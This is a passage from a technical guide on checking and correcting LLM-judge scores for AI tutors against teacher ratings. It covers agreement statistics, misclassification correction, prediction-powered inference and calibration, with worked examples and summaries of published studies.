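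The team should also treat estimates from the 200 ratings as rough. The sample contains only 22 failures, so the 95% interval for the share of failures the judge catches runs from 13% to 48%. The interval for kappa runs from about 0 to 0.54.

### Statistics for other scales

Cohen's kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad, which makes sense for a yes-or-no question but not for ordered labels. MRBench's annotators answered "yes", "to some extent" or "no", and confusing "yes" with "no" is worse than confusing "yes" with "to some extent". Weighted kappa takes this into account:

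$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,p_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,e_{ij}}.$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the share of replies that get label $i$ from one rater and $j$ from the other, $e_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance, and $w_{ij}$ is the penalty for that combination. With the common choice $w_{ij} = (i-j)^2$, confusing "yes" with "no" carries four times the penalty of a one-step disagreement.

Krippendorff's alpha has a similar form, $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, with missing ratings and with several kinds of scale, so it would suit the team if five teachers each rated a different but overlapping batch of replies. Fleiss' kappa, which many tutoring studies report, also handles more than two raters but treats the labels as unordered.

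For scores on a long scale, such as 0 to 10, the team may care only about order. Spearman's rank correlation replaces each score with its rank and then correlates the ranks. A judge that gives 3, 4 and 5 to replies that a teacher scores 1, 2 and 3 has a perfect rank correlation but no exact agreement. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation is also unaffected by a constant difference like this one. The judge could still be useful for choosing between A and B, but the team shouldn't report its average score as if a teacher had given it.

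| Ratings | Suitable statistic | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, two raters | Cohen's kappa | Whether the judge is too lenient or too strict |
| Ordered labels, two raters | Weighted kappa | How much the result depends on the penalties |
| Several raters, some ratings missing | Krippendorff's alpha | One rater who disagrees with everyone else |
| Long numerical scale, order matters | Spearman's rank correlation | Leniency and bunched scores |

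Studies of tutoring judges often report F1 as well. For a given label, it is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ counts the replies that both judge and human give that label, $FP$ those that only the judge does, and $FN$ those that only the human does. In the team's table, F1 is 0.93 for "pass" and 0.33 for "fail". Macro-F1, the plain average over the labels, is 0.63. An F1 without a named label is therefore hard to interpret. Publishing the four counts lets readers calculate any of these figures themselves.

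### Human agreement as the yardstick

To tell whether a judge is good enough, it helps to compare its kappa with the kappa between two people rating the same replies. This is more informative than checking whether the judge's kappa is above 0.6, which researchers often describe as "substantial". If two teachers reach a kappa of 0.7, a judge at 0.27 is a poor substitute for either of them. If the teachers reach only 0.3, the same judge is about as good as another teacher, but the rating question probably needs rewriting.

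In *TutorBench*, Srinivasa, Che and colleagues made this comparison for a benchmark of high-school science and maths tutoring. Their judge, Claude Sonnet 4, gave pass or fail marks on criteria written separately for each task. The researchers collected three expert ratings on each of 2,475 criteria from 250 tasks. Pairs of experts agreed 75% of the time, and the judge agreed with the experts 78% of the time, so on this measure replacing an expert with the judge doesn't reduce agreement. But the figures don't correct for chance agreement, and the researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4 because it agreed best with human ratings among several models. If they used the same ratings to choose the judge and to measure its agreement, 78% is slightly too high.

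They also compared the judge with the experts' majority vote on the 1,900 most important criteria. The judge had an F1 of 0.82, while the best single expert had 0.91. This gap overstates the judge's disadvantage, because the 0.91 belongs to the best of 69 experts, on the 321 criteria that person rated, and the expert's own vote counted towards the majority. If pairs of experts agree 75% of the time, the average expert agrees with the majority 87.5% of the time. The judge had no vote, so it is fairer to compare its ratings with those of individual experts than with the majority vote.

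Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the human yardstick into a formal test of whether a judge may replace a human rater. It requires at least three raters and between 50 and 100 items, and works as follows:

1. Leave out one rater, $j$. For each reply, check how well the judge's label matches the remaining raters' labels, and how well rater $j$'s label matches them.
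2. Calculate $\rho_j^f$, the share of replies on which the judge does at least as well as rater $j$, and $\rho_j^h$, the share on which rater $j$ does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether $\rho_j^f > \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$. The allowance $\varepsilon$ gives the judge some credit for being cheaper.
4. Repeat this for every rater and correct for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

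The test gives a clearer decision than a kappa or an F1, but that decision can be wrong for the team's question. Suppose three teachers rate 100 replies, and the first fails 11 of them. Of those 11, the other two teachers both fail 5, both pass 2 and split on 4. A judge that passes every reply would lose to the first teacher on 5 replies, win on 2 and tie on 93. That makes $\rho_1^f = 0.95$ and $\rho_1^h = 0.98$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the test statistic is about −2.6, which counts as a win for the judge over the first teacher. If the other teachers' ratings are similar, the judge passes the test even though it gives every reply the same rating.

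Calderon and colleagues propose a modification of the test for unbalanced labels. The team would need something like it, or could run the test on a sample with many more bad replies. On nine of the ten datasets Calderon and colleagues tried, at least one of six LLMs passed with at least one prompting technique. This criterion is generous because there were many combinations to choose from, but the result shows that replacing a rater is sometimes reasonable. Adding examples to the prompt generally helped, while asking the model to reason first did not bring similar gains.

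Three ratings on each of 50 replies would already take three-quarters of the team's budget, and the same three teachers would have to rate every reply. *AltRA-Test* (2026) allows different people to rate different items. It compares agreement within panels of human raters before and after the LLM replaces one person. About 100 items are often enough, so two ratings on each of 100 replies might suit the team. In experiments on real data, LLMs passed the test in about half of the setups, and the result depended mainly on the task.

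### What judges get right about tutoring

The BEA 2025 competition is the largest comparison on teaching quality. More than 50 teams tried to predict the human labels on 1,547 tutor replies to students' mistakes. The labels covered whether the reply recognised the mistake, located it, gave useful guidance and made clear what the student should do next. In *AITutor-EvalKit*, Naeem, Maurya and colleagues (2025) later tested three other judges on the same replies: GPT-5; Prometheus2, an older open model trained to evaluate text; and a small model (2 billion parameters) that they fine-tuned on MRBench's labels. The table gives macro-F1 scores.

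| Quality | Best competition entry | Small fine-tuned model | GPT-5 | Prometheus2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the mistake | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Locates the mistake | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Gives useful guidance | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Makes the next step clear | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.43 |

Accuracy would make the results look better than macro-F1 does. A judge that always answered "yes" when asked whether the tutor recognised the mistake would be right for 74% of the replies, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.28. GPT-5's accuracy on this question was lower, at 67%, although its macro-F1 was much higher.

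Some of the difficulty comes from the middle label, "to some extent". When Kochmar and colleagues merged it with "yes", the best score rose from 0.72 to 0.92 for recognising mistakes and from 0.60 to 0.84 for locating them. So the programs were fairly good at identifying complete failures but worse at identifying partial success, where the boundary partly depends on the raters' conventions.

This may also explain why such a small model beat GPT-5 on two of the four qualities. It had learned from more than 2,000 labelled replies how these particular annotators judged borderline replies. GPT-5 had to infer that from the prompt, so its lower score doesn't necessarily mean it was worse at interpreting the replies. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, and newer models may do better. The team can't train a model on 200 ratings, but it can put a few borderline examples in the judge's prompt.

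The first results from MRBench were much worse. Maurya and colleagues used Prometheus2 and Llama 3.1 8B as judges, and most of the correlations with human ratings were negative, some as low as −0.80. Their human annotators had an average kappa of 0.71 with each other. The researchers concluded that the judges were unreliable, which seems right, but judges that simply could not assess teaching should have produced correlations near zero. The judges may have used the scale backwards, because the prompt asked for a 1 if the answer was "yes" and a 3 if it was "no", whereas better work usually gets a higher score. The team can check whether its own judge does this by reading a dozen scored replies.

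Judges seem to do best on tone. Pauzi, Dodman and Mavrikis, in *Automating Pedagogical Evaluation of LLM-based Conversational Agents*, compared a judge with 12 human raters on dialogues between a student and a tutor that was meant to teach by asking questions. The judge was Google's LearnLM. The typical kappas were:

| Question about the tutor | Kappa with human raters |
|---|---|
| Is the tone encouraging? | 0.97 |
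| Is it clear what to do next? | 0.83 |
| Does it help without giving the answer? | 0.62 |
| Does the conversation flow naturally? | 0.39 |
| Does it acknowledge the student's mistake? | 0.28 |
| Does it recognise the student's mistake? | 0.20 |

The pilot's high score for tone is encouraging but tentative. The pilot used only six dialogue excerpts, all synthetic, and with six items a single changed answer can move kappa from 1 to 0.67. Raters could also answer "not applicable" if the student had made no mistake, so some of the disagreement may have been about the student rather than the tutor. MRBench found negative correlations for tone, though its reversed scale may explain them.

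The weakness at recognising errors has better support, since Khan Academy's judge for mathematical errors also missed many of them. A plausible explanation is that a judge can assess tone from the wording of a reply, but must work through the maths to find a mistake before it can decide whether the tutor recognised it.

If this is right, giving the judge the relevant facts should help, and *MMTutorBench* suggests that it does. In an initial comparison with experts, the correlation with human scores was 0.725 for a judge with rubrics written for each problem and 0.625 for a judge without them. On the 100 extra items, which included many hard problems, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.45. The gap was wider on hard problems than on easier ones, and on the 49 hardest the correlations were 0.80 and 0.16. The team should at least put a verified solution in the prompt when asking the judge "Is the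 reply correct?"

### Two judges can share a mistake

Human ratings are expensive, but checking one LLM judge against another does not replace them, because two judges can agree with each other more closely than with human experts. *MMTutorBench* reports a correlation above 0.98 between two judges from different developers, o4-mini and Qwen3-30B, and presents this as evidence that its evaluation is robust and that bias from any one judge is small. Its initial comparison with human experts found a correlation of 0.725.

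The two figures are not directly comparable. The 0.98 is for the average scores of 12 AI tutors, and averaging over hundreds of problems removes most of the random error. The tutors also differed a lot in quality, which makes it easier for judges to agree on their ranking. Agreement on single replies could be much lower.

Even for single replies, though, high agreement between judges would not show that they were right. Suppose each judge's score is the sum of the reply's real quality, a bias that both judges share and some random noise. Let $q$, $b$ and $e$ be the shares of the variance that come from each, with $q + b + e = 1$. If the three parts are independent, then

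$$r_{\text{judge, judge}} = q + b, \qquad r_{\text{judge, quality}} = \sqrt{q}.$$

With $q = 0.53$, $b = 0.45$ and $e = 0.02$, the judges' scores would correlate at 0.98 with each other but only 0.73 with quality. Almost half of the variation in their scores would be bias, and comparing the judges with each other would never reveal it.

Judges can share a bias if they both favour long replies, learned from similar text, or rely on the same faulty rubric. *MMTutorBench* used an LLM to draft its rubrics, and human reviewers had to correct 12.8% of them. Had those errors remained, both judges would have marked replies against the same wrong standard and agreed closely. The two judges did agree more closely on qualities with criteria specific to each problem than on general ones such as brevity, for which they gave one tutor average scores of 0.34 and 0.59 out of 1.

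Human raters, like LLM judges, can share a bias, and their ratings may predict learning poorly even when they agree. But human ratings are worth paying for because a teacher is less likely than a second LLM to make the same mistakes as the first. A second LLM judge is more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. If two judges disagree on whether a reply is correct, at least one of them is wrong, and the team can send that reply to a teacher. The team should also send some replies on which the judges agree, since any errors they share will be among those.

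## Correcting judge scores with a sample of human ratings

A judge that makes mistakes can still be useful if the team knows how often it makes them. The team can calibrate the judge by having teachers rate a random sample of the 2,000 replies, measuring the judge's errors on that sample, and adjusting its average score for the whole set. When this works, the adjusted average matches the one teachers would have given if they had rated every reply. It does not show what students learned, because the data include no measure of learning.

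### Pass/fail scores

Suppose that for each reply, the judge answers yes or no to the question "Does the reply leave the next step to the student?" To correct the judge's pass rate, the team needs to know its sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity, $Se$, is the share of replies the judge passes among those a teacher would pass. Specificity, $Sp$, is the share of replies the judge fails among those a teacher would fail.

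Let $\theta$ be the share of replies that are truly good and $p$ the share that the judge passes. The judge's passes consist of good replies it got right and bad replies it got wrong, so

$$p = \theta\,Se + (1-\theta)(1-Sp).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

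Now suppose the team has 1,000 replies from each tutor. The judge passes 70% of A's replies and 63.75% of B's, so A seems to be better. But the judge is worse at catching A's bad replies:

| | Tutor A | Tutor B |
|---|---|---|
| Share the judge passes | 70% | 63.75% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Corrected share of good replies | 60% | 65% |

The corrected score for A is $(0.70 + 0.60 - 1)/(0.90 + 0.60 - 1) = 0.30/0.50 = 0.60$. For B, it is $(0.6375 + 0.85 - 1)/(0.90 + 0.85 - 1) = 0.4875/0.75 = 0.65$. B is better by 5 percentage points, although its raw score was lower than A's.

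This could easily happen with real tutors. Tutor A might often give away the next step and then add a question, which the judge might take as a sign that the student still has work to do. If Tutor B gives away steps without adding questions, the judge will catch the giveaway more often.

### When the judge errs more on one tutor

An ordinary significance test does not detect this. With 1,000 independent replies per tutor, the difference between 70% and 63.75% has a p-value of about 0.003, so the team would report strong evidence for the worse tutor. In simulations for *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found that tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was highest when the judge's agreement with humans was "almost perfect". One likely reason is that when a judge has little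 random error, even a small bias looks statistically significant.

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives an exact formula for the distortion. For each tutor, take the bad replies that the judge passes and subtract the good replies that it fails, both as shares of all the tutor's replies:

$$b = (1-\theta)(1-Sp) - \theta(1-Se).$$

The error in the comparison is $b_A - b_B$. For A, $b$ is 16% minus 6%, or +10 points. For B, it is 5.25% minus 6.5%, or −1.25 points. The judge therefore favours A by 11.25 points, which turns B's 5-point lead into a 6.25-point deficit.

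Equal error rates also distort the comparison, though less badly. If the judge's specificity were 0.60 for both tutors, it would pass 70% of A's replies and 72.5% of B's. The order would be right, but the gap would be half its true size. In general, equal error rates multiply the true gap by $Se + Sp - 1$, whereas a constant bias on a graded scale leaves the gap unchanged.

Using all 200 ratings to estimate one sensitivity and one specificity for both tutors would double the sample behind each estimate, but in the example it would make the comparison less accurate. With a shared specificity of 0.725, midway between the tutors' true values, the formula gives 68% for A and 58% for B. A's false lead grows from 6.25 points to 10 because the formula divides the raw gap by 0.625.

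*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) includes a real-data example in which correcting a judge's scores made the error larger. It compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on multiple-choice biology questions with known answers. Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 points, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, placed it 12.7 points behind. After a correction that used the same judge error rates for both models, Gemma was 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. Using separate error rates for each model removed this false certainty, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points, which was too wide to show which model was more accurate.

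Fiedler recommends reporting $Se + Sp - 1$ for each system, along with the difference between the two values. This would have given a clear warning in biology, where the value was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. But a shared correction can mislead even when the difference is small. On maths questions, the interval for the difference included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction still put Gemma significantly behind.

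The team will also struggle to tell whether its judge treats A and B differently. Crayton's study compared how often six models made claims about invented films, cities and scientists under different kinds of prompt. The automatic scorer had a high F1 of 0.916 on 288 responses, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% for one prompt to 33.3% for another. Even these two rates were not significantly different, because each was based on so few responses. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference between false-positive rates of around 20% to 30% requires 292 truly negative responses per group. If the team rates 100 of A's replies, only about 40 will be bad, which is far too few.

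On 300 matched cases, one kind of pressure raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points according to the scorer, but by only 2.3 points according to the reference rater, with an interval that included zero. The reference raters were also LLMs, so the study shows how unequal error distorts a comparison but gives little evidence of how far the scorer was from human judgment.

### Why the correction can be unstable

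The denominator $Se + Sp - 1$, known as Youden's $J$, measures how much the judge's verdict depends on the quality of the reply. If sensitivity is 0.70 and specificity is 0.30, the judge passes 70% of good replies and 70% of bad ones. Its pass rate is therefore 70% for every tutor and carries no information about $\theta$. The formula can't be used in this case because the denominator is zero.

When $J$ is small but positive, the formula still works but magnifies errors. For A, where $J$ is 0.5, a one-point error in the judge's pass rate shifts the answer by two points. In the earlier 200-reply table, the judge's sensitivity and specificity add up to only 1.23, so $J$ is 0.23 and the same error shifts the answer by more than four points. The formula can also return impossible values. With A's error rates, any pass rate below 40% gives a negative share of good replies, which would suggest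 that the estimated error rates don't fit the data.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that takes all the sources of error into account. If the judge scores $n$ unrated replies, and teachers rate $m_1$ good and $m_0$ bad ones, the standard error is approximately

$$\frac{1}{J}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2\,Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + \frac{\theta^2\,Se(1-Se)}{m_1}}.$$

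(The full version adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples.)

If the team uses 100 of its ratings on A, it can expect about 60 good replies and 40 bad ones. The corrected share is then 60%, give or take 16 points. Scoring more replies with the judge would barely narrow the margin, because the last two terms depend only on the human ratings. Even with a million judge scores, the margin would still be 15 points.

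Lee and colleagues ran simulations with 1,000 judged replies, 200 ratings, and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The 95% intervals around the raw pass rate almost never contained the true value, except at a few values where the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The researchers also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous models' answers. For six models, the corrected intervals covered the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were wide, averaging between 18 and 27 points.

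### Dividing the ratings

Lee and colleagues also worked out how to divide a rating budget between good and bad replies. For a judge with high sensitivity and specificity, the best ratio is roughly

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} \approx \left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-Sp}{1-Se}}.$$

For B, this means about 41 bad replies in every 100, compared with 35 under random sampling. The researchers suggest first estimating the judge's error rates from a pilot of about ten good and ten bad replies, then applying the formula to the rest.

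Nobody knows which replies are bad until a teacher has rated them. If the team looks for bad replies among those the judge failed, it will overestimate specificity unless it applies the selection weights described earlier. When the gain is as small as B's, random sampling may be simpler, and the methods for graded scores normally assume it.

Lee and colleagues found that averaging the human ratings and ignoring the judge is often better than using the misclassification correction. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 before the correction can give a more precise estimate than averaging the same number of human ratings. Even with both at 0.90, the correction is more precise only if the true share of good replies is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 was close. On AlpacaEval,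 an easier benchmark, the older GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

### Graded scores and prediction-powered inference

Many judges give marks from 1 to 5, to which sensitivity and specificity don't apply. The team can instead use prediction-powered inference (PPI), which treats the judge's score as a prediction of the human score and measures the average prediction error on the human-rated sample.

Suppose the judge's average over all 2,000 replies is 3.90. On the 200 replies that teachers rated, the judge's average is 3.85 and the teachers' is 3.45. The judge is therefore 0.40 too generous, and the corrected average is

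$$3.90 + (3.45 - 3.85) = 3.50.$$

Reordering the same sum shows what the judge contributes: $3.45 + (3.90 - 3.85) = 3.50$. The teachers' average of 3.45 is already an unbiased estimate for all the replies, but the 200 they happened to rate may be slightly worse than the rest. The judge scored every reply, and its average for those 200 is 0.05 lower than its average for the full set, so the method raises the teachers' average by 0.05.

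If the judge is unreliable, its 0.05 could be mostly noise. A tuned version of the method, PPI++, therefore multiplies the adjustment by a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat{\theta} = \text{human average} + \lambda\,(\text{judge's average on all replies} - \text{judge's average on rated replies}).$$

The best $\lambda$ is roughly the slope of a line that predicts human scores from judge scores. With a slope of 0.5, the estimate would be 3.475. If the judge's scores are unrelated to the teachers', the slope is zero and the estimate is the plain human average. This makes PPI++ much safer than the misclassification correction, which magnifies the noise from a poor judge.

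PPI also works for pass/fail scores, with a pass counting as 1 and a fail as 0. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI is always more precise than the misclassification correction in large samples, unless the judge is perfect. They also proved that PPI++ with the best $\lambda$ is as precise as any standard method can be on such data. In simulations where the judge had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, the misclassification correction gave intervals about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

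The figures below compare the methods for tutors A and B, with 100 randomly chosen ratings per tutor. They assume that every estimate equals its expected value.

| Method | B's estimated lead | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −6 points | ±4 |
| Misclassification correction, separate for each tutor | +5 points | ±19 |
| Human ratings alone | +5 points | ±13 |
| PPI | +5 points | ±12 |
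| PPI++ | +5 points | ±11 |

The raw judge scores have by far the smallest margin and are the only ones with the wrong sign. PPI++ is the best of the valid methods, but it still can't show that B is better. Teachers would have to rate about 600 replies from each tutor to reduce the PPI++ margin to 5 points. With 200 ratings, the team can conclude only that the judge's higher scores for A are not trustworthy.

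Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on real preferences from Chatbot Arena, comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, were weak at this task, with sensitivity and specificity summing to between 1.14 and 1.46. The researchers calculated 90% intervals a thousand times, using human labels for a random 10% of the comparisons. In several of the model comparisons, intervals from raw judge verdicts never contained the true win rate. PPI++ intervals contained it close to 90% of the time and had average widths of 27 to 30 points. The misclassification correction gave widths of 76 to 96 points on a 100-point scale.

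PPI++ clearly did better here than the older correction, but it is less clear that the judges helped at all. The 10% samples contained 41 to 49 human labels, which by the usual formula would alone give a 90% interval about 24 to 26 points wide. The judges were so weak that the team would have lost nothing by using only the human labels.

### When the rated sample is not typical

PPI relies on the human-rated replies being a random sample of those the judge scored. If the team oversampled difficult cases, it must use weights here too. If it reuses last term's ratings and the tutor has since improved, the judge's average error may have changed, because a judge that mostly errs on bad replies will err less when there are fewer of them.

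The misclassification correction works even if the share of good replies changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation in which the true share was 50% but the share in the rated sample varied from 25% to 75%. The correction remained unbiased, while PPI was biased whenever the two shares differed. This advantage is limited because a new version of a tutor may make different kinds of mistakes and so change the judge's error rates too.

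A large pool of judge scores can make an estimate look more certain than it is. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) finds that confidence intervals contain the true value less often as the pool of unrated items grows while the number of human ratings stays fixed. It also finds that letting a judge reason at greater length doesn't necessarily help. On ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in maths solutions, the bias of the raw judge scores grew as the word budget for reasoning rose from 50 to 3,000.

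### Correcting for length, position and model family

The judge's error may differ between A and B partly because of a known factor, such as reply length. Suppose the judge scores short replies 0.2 higher than teachers do and long replies 0.6 higher, whichever tutor wrote them. If a quarter of A's replies are long and three-quarters of B's are, the judge will overrate A by 0.3 on average and B by 0.5. A shared correction of 0.4 would leave B with an undeserved advantage of 0.2. Correcting short and long replies separately would remove that advantage, and the team could still pool its ratings of A and B.

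*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) extends this idea to many groups at once, using multicalibration. A judge is calibrated for a group if, when it is 70% confident that the first of two answers is better, people prefer the first answer about 70% of the time in that group. Multicalibration adjusts the judge's confidence until this is roughly true for every group the method can identify. The groups can come from a list, with entries such as "the first answer is longer", or the method can search for them in numerical representations of the answers.

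The study tested the method, CaLLM, on five sets of paired answers, with an open model called Muse-Glimmer-30B as the judge. When it was not given a list of groups, CaLLM reduced the median calibration error by about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. Supplying the list reduced the error further, by an average of about 32% for length. The judge's accuracy at predicting human preferences also rose, by 4.6 percentage points on average.

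With 200 ratings, the team probably has too few for the full method. The smallest of the study's five datasets had 709 comparisons, four-fifths of which were available for calibration in each round, and the improvements were largest on datasets with tens of thousands. Estimates for rare groups are weak, and the study covers only pairwise comparisons. The team could still correct for one or two broad groups chosen in advance, such as short and long replies, but it could not expect to discover unknown biases.

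### Reusing a correction on new versions

If the team tries a new prompt every week, it can't collect 100 ratings for each, so it will want to reuse what it learned about the judge from rating earlier prompts. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes a way to do this and to check whether those lessons still hold.

The first step is to learn a map from judge scores to human scores with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never goes down as the judge score rises. Suppose that teachers' average ratings for replies with judge scores of 1 to 5 are 1.8, 2.6, 2.4, 3.3 and 4.1. The teachers rated replies with a judge score of 3 slightly lower than those with a 2, probably because of noise. If there are equally many of each, isotonic regression replaces both averages with 2.5 and leaves the others alone. A judge score of 5 then counts as 4.1. The map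 doesn't have to be a straight line, and it reproduces the teachers' overall average exactly on the replies used to fit it.

The map can also account for reply length. The team then applies the map to all the judge scores, averages the results, and, as in PPI, adds a correction for the average error that remains on the rated replies. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, a flexible map gave narrower intervals than PPI++ when human scores did not rise linearly with judge scores.

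Landesberg and Narayan recommend collecting 50 to 200 new human ratings for each new version and running what they call a transport test. The team subtracts the old map's predicted score from the human score for each rated reply, then averages these differences, or residuals. If the average is clearly different from zero, the map doesn't carry over, and the team should fit a new one or stop reporting absolute scores for that version.

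The researchers tested their method on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts answered by five systems. Four were ordinary variants of Llama models and one had instructions to be unhelpful. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, was the "oracle" that supplied the true scores. With oracle scores for only 5% of the prompts, the method ranked 99% of pairs of systems correctly, at about a fourteenth of the cost of using the oracle for everything. The average was 94% across all the sample sizes and budgets tested.

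The improvement in ranking was modest, because the raw judge scores already ranked 90.9% of pairs correctly. Isotonic regression on the judge score alone raised this to 91.8%, and taking length into account raised it to 94.4%. Four of the ten pairs included the deliberately unhelpful system, which should be easy to rank last. Two versions of a real tutor may be much harder to tell apart.

The effect on the confidence intervals was far larger. Nominal 95% intervals around the raw judge scores never contained the true value in 50 repetitions. After calibration, about 95% of them did, if the researchers repeated the whole calibration on resampled data to account for uncertainty in the map. When they treated the map as exact, an easy mistake because calibrated scores look like ordinary data, coverage was only 15% to 52%.

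The three ordinary systems that were new to the map passed the transport test. The unhelpful system failed, with true scores averaging 0.31 below the predictions on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate test on coding problems, where unit tests provided the true scores, GPT-4o-mini failed when it judged its own answers, with an average residual of −0.065. A map fitted to one tutor's replies may therefore be inaccurate for a tutor from the judge's own model family.

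The main caveat is that the "oracle" in the main experiment was another LLM. The results show that a cheap OpenAI model's scores can be mapped onto those of an expensive one, but not how well either model's scores match human ratings. The transport test can't detect a mistake that both models share. Using teachers as the oracle wouldn't change the arithmetic, but it might change the success rates.

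The transport test is also weak with small samples. Suppose the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.8 on a scale from 1 to 5. With 50 ratings, the test has an 80% chance of detecting an average error of about 0.32, and with 200 ratings, about 0.16. If A and B differ by 0.1, passing the test doesn't rule out a judge error as large as that difference. The test also checks only the average error, so it would miss a judge that scored algebra too low and geometry too high by the same amount.

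With only two tutors, it makes more sense to correct each one's judge scores with human ratings of that tutor. The transport test is more useful for the tenth version than for the second. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from theory, arguing that reliable inference requires continued sampling of human judgments unless the judge reproduces them perfectly.

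### How many ratings a judge can save

The benefit of adding a judge depends on how well its scores predict individual human ratings. Let $R^2$ be the share of the variance in human ratings that the judge's scores explain. With a very large pool of judge scores and the best linear correction, the standard deviation of the estimate falls by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1 - R^2}$$

compared with using the human ratings alone. This is equivalent to having $1/(1-R^2)$ times as many ratings:

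| $R^2$ | Reduction in standard deviation | What 200 ratings are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.085 | 4.3% | 219 |
| 0.20 | 10.6% | 250 |
| 0.40 | 22.5% | 333 |
| 0.60 | 36.8% | 500 |

The first row comes from *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026), which compared 33 setups of real LLM judges with 4,501 human ratings from a survey. In the survey, people with experience of an occupation rated AI responses to tasks from that occupation. Most setups' scores partly matched people's preferences among the responses, but the share of responses that setups rated good enough to use ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, compared with 61.1% for the workers.

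Isotonic calibration almost completely solved the problem of scale, reducing the average error to at most 0.003 points on a nine-point scale for every setup with near-complete data. But we can learn little about the judges from this, because the human ratings had supplied the right average. When Lyu and Thompson calibrated the share of acceptable responses directly, a constant fitted to human ratings without a judge did about equally well.

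The calibrated scores explained at most 8.5% of the variance in individual ratings. A judge can therefore reduce the standard deviation by at most about 4.3% in this setting, and the measured reductions were no larger. Lyu and Thompson's more cautious procedure, which accounts for uncertainty in the calibration, produced wider intervals than human ratings alone at every budget they tried.

A team's own limit may differ from 8.5%. That figure comes from workplace tasks with only one rating per response, so much of the unexplained variance may be rating noise. A narrow question about a maths reply should also be easier to predict than whether a manager would accept a case summary. In the study of maths tutors with six raters per reply, the judge's estimated correlation with a single rater was 0.54, which gives an $R^2$ of 0.29 and would make 200 ratings worth about 280. For the pass/fail question,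 $R^2$ is 0.29 for A and 0.55 for B.

Calibration also has to match the number that the team plans to report. Lyu and Thompson calibrated the judges' average scores, then counted how many calibrated scores reached the acceptance threshold. The resulting share was still typically wrong by 10.7 points. Calibrated scores bunch around the middle, so too few of them reach a high threshold. To report the share of replies that teachers would give at least 4 out of 5, the team should calibrate that share directly.

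Arawjo suggests that a judge is worth using for this purpose if its squared correlation with human scores is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. Arawjo's software also requires at least 15 human labels to calculate a correction. The team can use its 200 ratings to calculate the squared correlation separately for A and B. If it is below 0.2 for either tutor, the team should report only the average of the human ratings.

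## Whether judge scores and human ratings track what students learn

Calibrated judge scores still only estimate teachers' ratings. To find out whether highly rated teaching goes with more learning, researchers need ratings and test results for the same teaching, and such data are rare. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, count only two major studies that collected both. Both recorded ordinary American classrooms, so the most direct evidence on LLM judges and learning concerns human teachers talking to whole classes.

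### How the comparison with learning works

Hardy and Kim used maths lessons that the National Center for Teacher Effectiveness (NCTE) recorded in fourth and fifth grade between 2010 and 2013. For learning, the dataset has value-added measures, which estimate how much a teacher's students gained beyond what their earlier scores predict. *Inferring constructs of effective teaching from classroom observations* (2015) describes the usual method, a regression of students' test scores on their previous year's scores and their backgrounds. In a simple version, the score of student $i$ in teacher $j$'s class is

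$$A_{ij} = \beta P_{ij} + \gamma X_{ij} + \mu_j + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $P_{ij}$ is last year's score, $X_{ij}$ describes the student's background, $\varepsilon_{ij}$ covers everything else, and $\mu_j$ is the teacher's value-added. If a teacher's students finish the year 3 points above similar students elsewhere, the teacher's value-added is about 3 points.

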